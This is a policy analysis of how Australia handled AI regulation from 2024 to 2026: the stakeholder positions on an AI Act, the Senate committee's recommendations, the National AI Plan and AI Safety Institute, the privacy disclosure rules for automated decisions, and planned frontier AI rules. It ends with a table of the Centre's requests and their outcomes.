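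On the other side, the Tech Council, whose members include Atlassian and Canva, opposed both an overarching Act and a single AI regulator. Swan quotes its warning that a new regulator would be "time-consuming and costly" and would probably concentrate expertise in one place when every regulator needs some. The four big banks also opposed a standalone Act. They already answer to several regulators, so they had good reason to fear duplication. One of those regulators, ASIC, which oversees companies and financial services, shared the concern. In *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), it preferred either of the other two options to an Act because they would make it clearer which regulator was responsible for what, but it accepted that an Act might regulate the AI supply chain more efficiently.

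The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), made the most developed case for a framework law. It supported the guardrails and the use of human rights to define high-risk AI. But it doubted that one new regulator could have enough expertise in privacy, copyright and critical infrastructure security, all of which the guardrail on data involves. It also expected people to be confused about where to complain. Since many of the harms were still poorly understood, it thought the government should first strengthen existing laws and set up a strong body to coordinate the regulators, and consider an AI regulator later.

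The OAIC's objections are practical, and the agency knows how regulators overlap. It also had an interest in the outcome, since it called itself "in many ways the default regulator of AI" and would have kept that role under a framework law. Its recent record was mixed, as it had dropped the Clearview AI case only two months earlier. The Privacy Act also exempts most businesses with a turnover of $3 million or less. If Parliament enforced the guardrails mainly through privacy law, a small firm could use the same hiring program as a bank without the same duties.

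Much of the case against an AI Act was a case against creating a new regulator, but the department had said that an existing regulator with wider powers could enforce the Act. That would avoid much of the cost that worried the Tech Council. The other options offered no equally simple way to regulate a software company that builds a biased program and sells it to a hundred employers. Farthing and colleagues thought that either a framework law or an AI Act could work if Parliament drafted it carefully. That is probably right, but a framework law would require Parliament to amend many statutes, and job applicants would lack the new protection under any statute it had not yet amended.

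Rights groups did not all take the same view. Electronic Frontiers Australia, which campaigns for digital rights, saw little need for AI-specific law in 2023 but criticised the government in 2025 for having no such law. Swan's report that "human rights organisations" supported a standalone Act is therefore too broad to show what any particular group wanted, and the only rights body it names is the Commission. No known publication by the Centre shows which of the three options it preferred.

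## What the government decided, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024 the government thought existing law was not good enough for high-risk AI, but by December 2025 it had decided to rely on it. In 2026 it began planning new rules, this time for the companies that build the most capable models.

### The interim response

On 17 January 2024, the Australian Government replied to its first consultation. It wrote that the regulatory framework "likely does not sufficiently address known risks" from AI. Its main worry was that existing laws mostly apply after someone has been harmed, while an AI system can repeat a mistake across thousands of people before anyone complains. Almost all respondents wanted the government to act, and they broadly agreed that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumers and academics were more likely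 to want new ones.

The government committed only to consulting on the case for guardrails and the form they might take, and did not promise to legislate. It planned in one passage to consider "what mandatory safeguards are appropriate", and in another "whether mandatory safeguards are appropriate". It immediately started work on a voluntary safety standard, talks with industry about voluntary labels for AI-generated material, and a temporary expert group. When it dropped the guardrails almost two years later, it was therefore abandoning a proposal, although readers of the detailed paper of September 2024 had good reason to expect a law.

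The government set out five principles to guide its work, including a risk-based approach. None of them mentions human rights. Respondents had suggested banning behavioural manipulation, social scoring and real-time facial recognition in public. The government recorded these suggestions but did not adopt any. The body of its response does not mention the Centre.

### The Senate committee recommends an Act

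The Centre had more success in the Senate. It gave evidence at a public hearing on 16 July 2024, where Labor senators Lisa Darmanin and Tony Sheldon, the committee's chair, asked it to follow up in writing. The Centre replied on 30 July about AI regulation and the use of AI in public decisions. Its answers appear in the Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents*.

The committee quoted those answers in the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of its final report. According to the committee, the Centre recommended a model similar to the EU's AI Act and particularly liked its transparency duties, under which developers and deployers must keep detailed documentation and people must be able to identify AI-generated content. The committee's account is the clearest evidence that the Centre wanted an EU-style law, since the Centre's May submission had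 asked Parliament only to consider a risk-based approach. The committee also took its description of Canada's bill from that submission, including the claim that the bill held high-impact systems to human rights standards.

The Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) contains 13 recommendations. The first calls for "new, whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation to regulate high-risk uses of AI", which was the department's third option, a standalone AI Act. The committee feared that if Parliament amended existing laws one at a time, some rights would go unprotected while it worked on others. Parliament would also have to revise many statutes each time the technology changed. The committee accepted that an Act might duplicate existing rules but thought consistent coverage was worth the risk. It still wanted separate amendments in areas such as workplace safety.

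Another of the committee's reasons for an Act was that it expected one to fit with the approaches of the EU, Canada, Britain and the United States. That reason weakened within two months, when Canada's bill lapsed and President Trump revoked the American executive order on AI.

The committee also wanted the Act to list general-purpose models as high-risk, partly because of how their developers had answered its questions. Senators gave Google a list of 28 products and asked which had supplied user data for training. Google replied that it trained its models on publicly available data, and referred the senators to its privacy policy. Meta confirmed that it had trained AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, but would not say whether this included photos of children posted by adults. The committee concluded that companies rich enough to build such models could afford to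 comply with strict rules. They probably could, but whether a company can afford to comply is separate from how much harm its model might do. The evidence about training data better supports rules on privacy and copyright than treating every general-purpose model like a hiring program.

The committee adopted much less of what the Centre wanted on human rights. It did not recommend basing the Act on human rights law. It came closest in its fifth recommendation, which would define high-risk AI to include systems that affect people's rights at work.

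The Coalition was in opposition, as it is now, and two of its senators on the committee, McGrath and Reynolds, disagreed with much of the government's record. In *Dissenting report*, they complained that "absolutely nothing has happened" in ten months. This was unfair, since the government had published the proposals paper and a voluntary safety standard, and Parliament had made sharing sexual deepfakes a crime. But none of the guardrails had become law. The senators wanted AI policy to protect cyber security, intellectual property, national security and democratic institutions without holding back jobs and productivity. They did not list human rights, so the Centre could not expect much more from the Coalition than from the government.

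### The National AI Plan

Ed Husic, the minister who had proposed the guardrails, lost the portfolio after the May 2025 election, and Tim Ayres replaced him. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing work on the guardrails until the government had finished reviewing gaps in existing law. On 2 December Ayres released the *National AI Plan*. In AAP's *Transformative national AI plan set to be released*, Ayres said the plan aimed to capture the economic opportunities of AI, share the benefits and keep Australians safe.

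The Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe* sets out the plan's approach to regulation. Established laws would "remain the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks", and each regulator would stay responsible for AI in its own field. For example, the privacy regulator would deal with misuse of personal data, and the Australian Human Rights Commission would deal with complaints of discrimination. This resembles the department's first option from 2024, but without the guardrails.

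A reasonable argument for this approach is that the existing regulators know their fields. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, told the Senate committee in May 2024 that discrimination law already covered new technology. She thought the government should adapt existing laws where it could, then write specific rules for the remaining gaps.

By then the department had begun finding gaps. As the committee noted, the proposals paper warned that many laws are written as if a human makes each decision, which leaves it unclear who is responsible when a machine does. The paper also warned that people harmed by AI might not find out enough about a system to use the rights they already have. The guardrails were meant to fix these problems, which remained after the guardrails were dropped.

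The government described existing laws as "actively enforced and continuously adapted", a generous description. Its interim response had pointed to planned reforms of privacy, online safety and misinformation law. Parliament passed a first set of privacy amendments in late 2024, but the government abandoned its misinformation bill that November because it could not get it through the Senate. When the government replied to the Senate committee in April 2026, its main online safety reform, a digital duty of care, was still only a commitment. Relying on existing law therefore also requires winning a series of votes in Parliament, much as an AI Act would.

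In its *Media Release* (2025), Digital Rights Watch called the plan "thin" and accused the government of giving in to big technology companies. It welcomed stronger powers for regulators, further privacy reform and a say for workers, but saw them as "future aspirations rather than concrete commitments". It wanted separate AI legislation to protect people before they were harmed.

Its claim that companies could now train AI on public and private data with "no guardrails" was overstated, because the Privacy Act still applied and the government had refused to create a copyright exception for AI training. Its point about acting before harm occurs is stronger, because outside a few fields such as medical devices, a company can sell a high-risk system in Australia without first showing anyone that it has tested it.

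Nicholas Davis, who co-wrote the facial recognition model law that the Centre had endorsed, was more positive. In the UTS Human Technology Institute's *Australia's National AI Plan* (2025), he said the plan "correctly puts workers and communities at its centre" and urged the government to move quickly from commitments to action. The Australian Human Rights Commission was more concerned that the government had dropped the idea of an AI Act, which it wrote would have provided "clear baseline protections for human rights", especially in high-risk uses.

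### The AI Safety Institute

The main new body in the plan was an AI Safety Institute, which is to test frontier models, share its findings with ministers and regulators, and work with similar bodies overseas. The Australian Government gave it $29.8 million over four years, then $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Britain gave £100 million in initial funding to the taskforce that became its own institute.

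The government said the institute "will not be a regulator". If its staff found that a model used in recruitment software marked down applicants who had taken time off to raise children, they could tell the Commission and the minister, but they could not order the company to fix the software or stop selling it. They might also never test the software, because their job is to study the most capable general models, not the thousands of products that companies build on them.

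### The reply to the Senate

In April 2026 the government responded to the committee's recommendations by grouping them by theme and describing its existing policies under each heading, rather than stating which ones it accepted, as governments usually do. It did not say whether it accepted the call for an AI Act, but it in practice rejected it by repeating that established laws would remain the foundation of its approach.

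The reply mentions neither the Centre nor human rights law, although the government referred generally to upholding Australians' rights. The department prepared the reply with 21 other departments and agencies, including the Electoral Commission and the eSafety Commissioner, who enforces online safety law. Its list of these bodies omits the Australian Human Rights Commission and the privacy regulator, which is strange because, without an AI Act, a person harmed by an automated decision will often have to rely on one of those two.

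The government called its approach "practical and risk-based", but it no longer used "risk-based" as the Centre had. The government now meant concentrating on particular threats, such as crime and abuse involving AI. It had promised, for example, to restrict access to "nudify" tools and undetectable stalking tools through app stores and search engines. These measures address real harms, including the sexual deepfakes that worried the Centre, but they place no duties on companies that sell hiring or credit software.

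Some of the evidence in the reply was also out of date. The government cited a 2025 study by Jobs and Skills Australia, an advisory agency, to show that AI was unlikely to displace many workers soon. The agency found that only 4 percent of the workforce was in occupations highly exposed to automation, and it expected the largest effects on employment to be at least a decade away. But the study was based on the abilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. A study of a three-year-old model was a poor guide to the next ten years, though the government acknowledged that the effects were uncertain.

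### Automated decisions

The government's work on its own automated decisions is more promising for the Centre. After Robodebt, the Attorney-General's Department is developing a framework for these decisions. It will be technology-neutral, so it could cover both fixed formulas and systems that learn from data. The government intends it to include safeguards and transparency requirements.

The Senate committee also wanted a body to monitor these decisions, as the royal commission had recommended. In April 2026 the government repeated that it had accepted the royal commission's recommendations, but did not say who would do the monitoring.

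The Australian Human Rights Commission had asked for stronger safeguards during the consultation on the framework. Its *Use of automated decision making by government* urged the government to carry out recommendations from the Commission's 2021 report. One would require an agency to assess the effect on human rights before using AI to make decisions, and another would let people ask an independent tribunal to review those decisions. Together they would give human rights the role in government decisions that the Centre wanted for AI regulation as a whole.

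From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including private companies, will have to disclose in their privacy policies how they use personal information in substantially automated decisions that affect people's rights or interests. They must describe the kinds of decisions involved and the kinds of information they use.

This will do little for the woman in the earlier example, who was rejected by the hiring program. She may be able to read on the employer's website that a program screens applications using work histories, but the policy need not say that the program rejected her application or that it counted her employment gap against her. Groups had asked the Senate committee for far more. The committee's chapter *Automated Decision-Making* reports that the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wanted people to receive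 understandable reasons, a fair chance to challenge the decision and information about where to get help. The Law Council argued that merely telling people that AI is used does not reduce the risk of discrimination.

A right to ask for an explanation would be more useful to her. A review of the Privacy Act proposed one in 2022, and the committee recommended adopting it. The government is still considering the idea as part of its work on government services. A right limited to those services would help a welfare recipient but not someone rejected by a private employer or a bank.

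The 2024 privacy amendments also created a right to sue for serious invasions of privacy, which took effect in June 2025. The person suing must show that the invasion was intentional or reckless. The right might help someone whose intimate images a company had misused, but it would not help a job applicant whose information the employer had handled lawfully but judged unfairly.

### New rules for frontier AI

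Anthony Albanese presented a strategy for regulating AI in a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, and the government's plans now include an Office of AI. The Human Rights Commissioner responded in a newspaper the next day with *Human Rights Belong at the Centre of Australia's AI Future*, arguing that AI was not only about productivity and national competitiveness, and that human rights had to be central to the new framework (Finlay, 2026). The Commissioner was still having to make the Centre's main argument more than two years after its submission.

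In September the government consulted on large data centres and on safety conditions for training frontier AI. It also has draft bills on privacy and on a digital duty of care, which would make technology companies responsible for preventing a range of online harms. It plans to legislate AI standards in early 2027.

In April the government was offering only an institute that could test and advise, so the regulator for frontier developers that Albanese promised in November would be a large change. But the planned law is much narrower than the Act the Senate committee wanted. It would apply to the developer of a very capable model, and probably not to a small software company that builds a biased hiring program or to the employer that buys it. The government has not settled whether "safety" will include discrimination. If it means only dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI,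 the law will do little about the harms the Centre described.

The new law would also have to apply to foreign companies. In 2024 the government noted that frontier AI was not being developed in Australia. Conditions that applied only to training would not bind a company that trains its model in California and sells access to it in Sydney.

### The Centre's requests and the outcome

The table includes features the Centre asked for directly and others, such as a well-resourced regulator, that it endorsed through the facial recognition model law. A match does not show that the Centre caused the decision. For example, the new disclosure duty came out of a review of the Privacy Act that began in 2020, well before the Centre wrote to the Senate.

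| Requested or endorsed | Decision as of 5 December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Binding risk-based rules | The government dropped the guardrails for high-risk uses. Its planned standards for frontier developers cover a much smaller group. | Rejected |
| A basis in human rights law | The human rights test for high-risk AI disappeared with the guardrails. The government relies on existing laws, such as those on discrimination and privacy. | Rejected |
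| Transparency | Privacy policies must disclose certain automated decisions from 10 December 2026. People have no general right to an explanation of their own case. | Partly adopted |
| Oversight by a well-resourced regulator | The AI Safety Institute cannot enforce rules. The government has promised a regulator for frontier AI but has not legislated. | Undecided |
| Remedies for people harmed | People can sue over serious invasions of privacy. They have no new remedy for unfair automated decisions. | Partly adopted |
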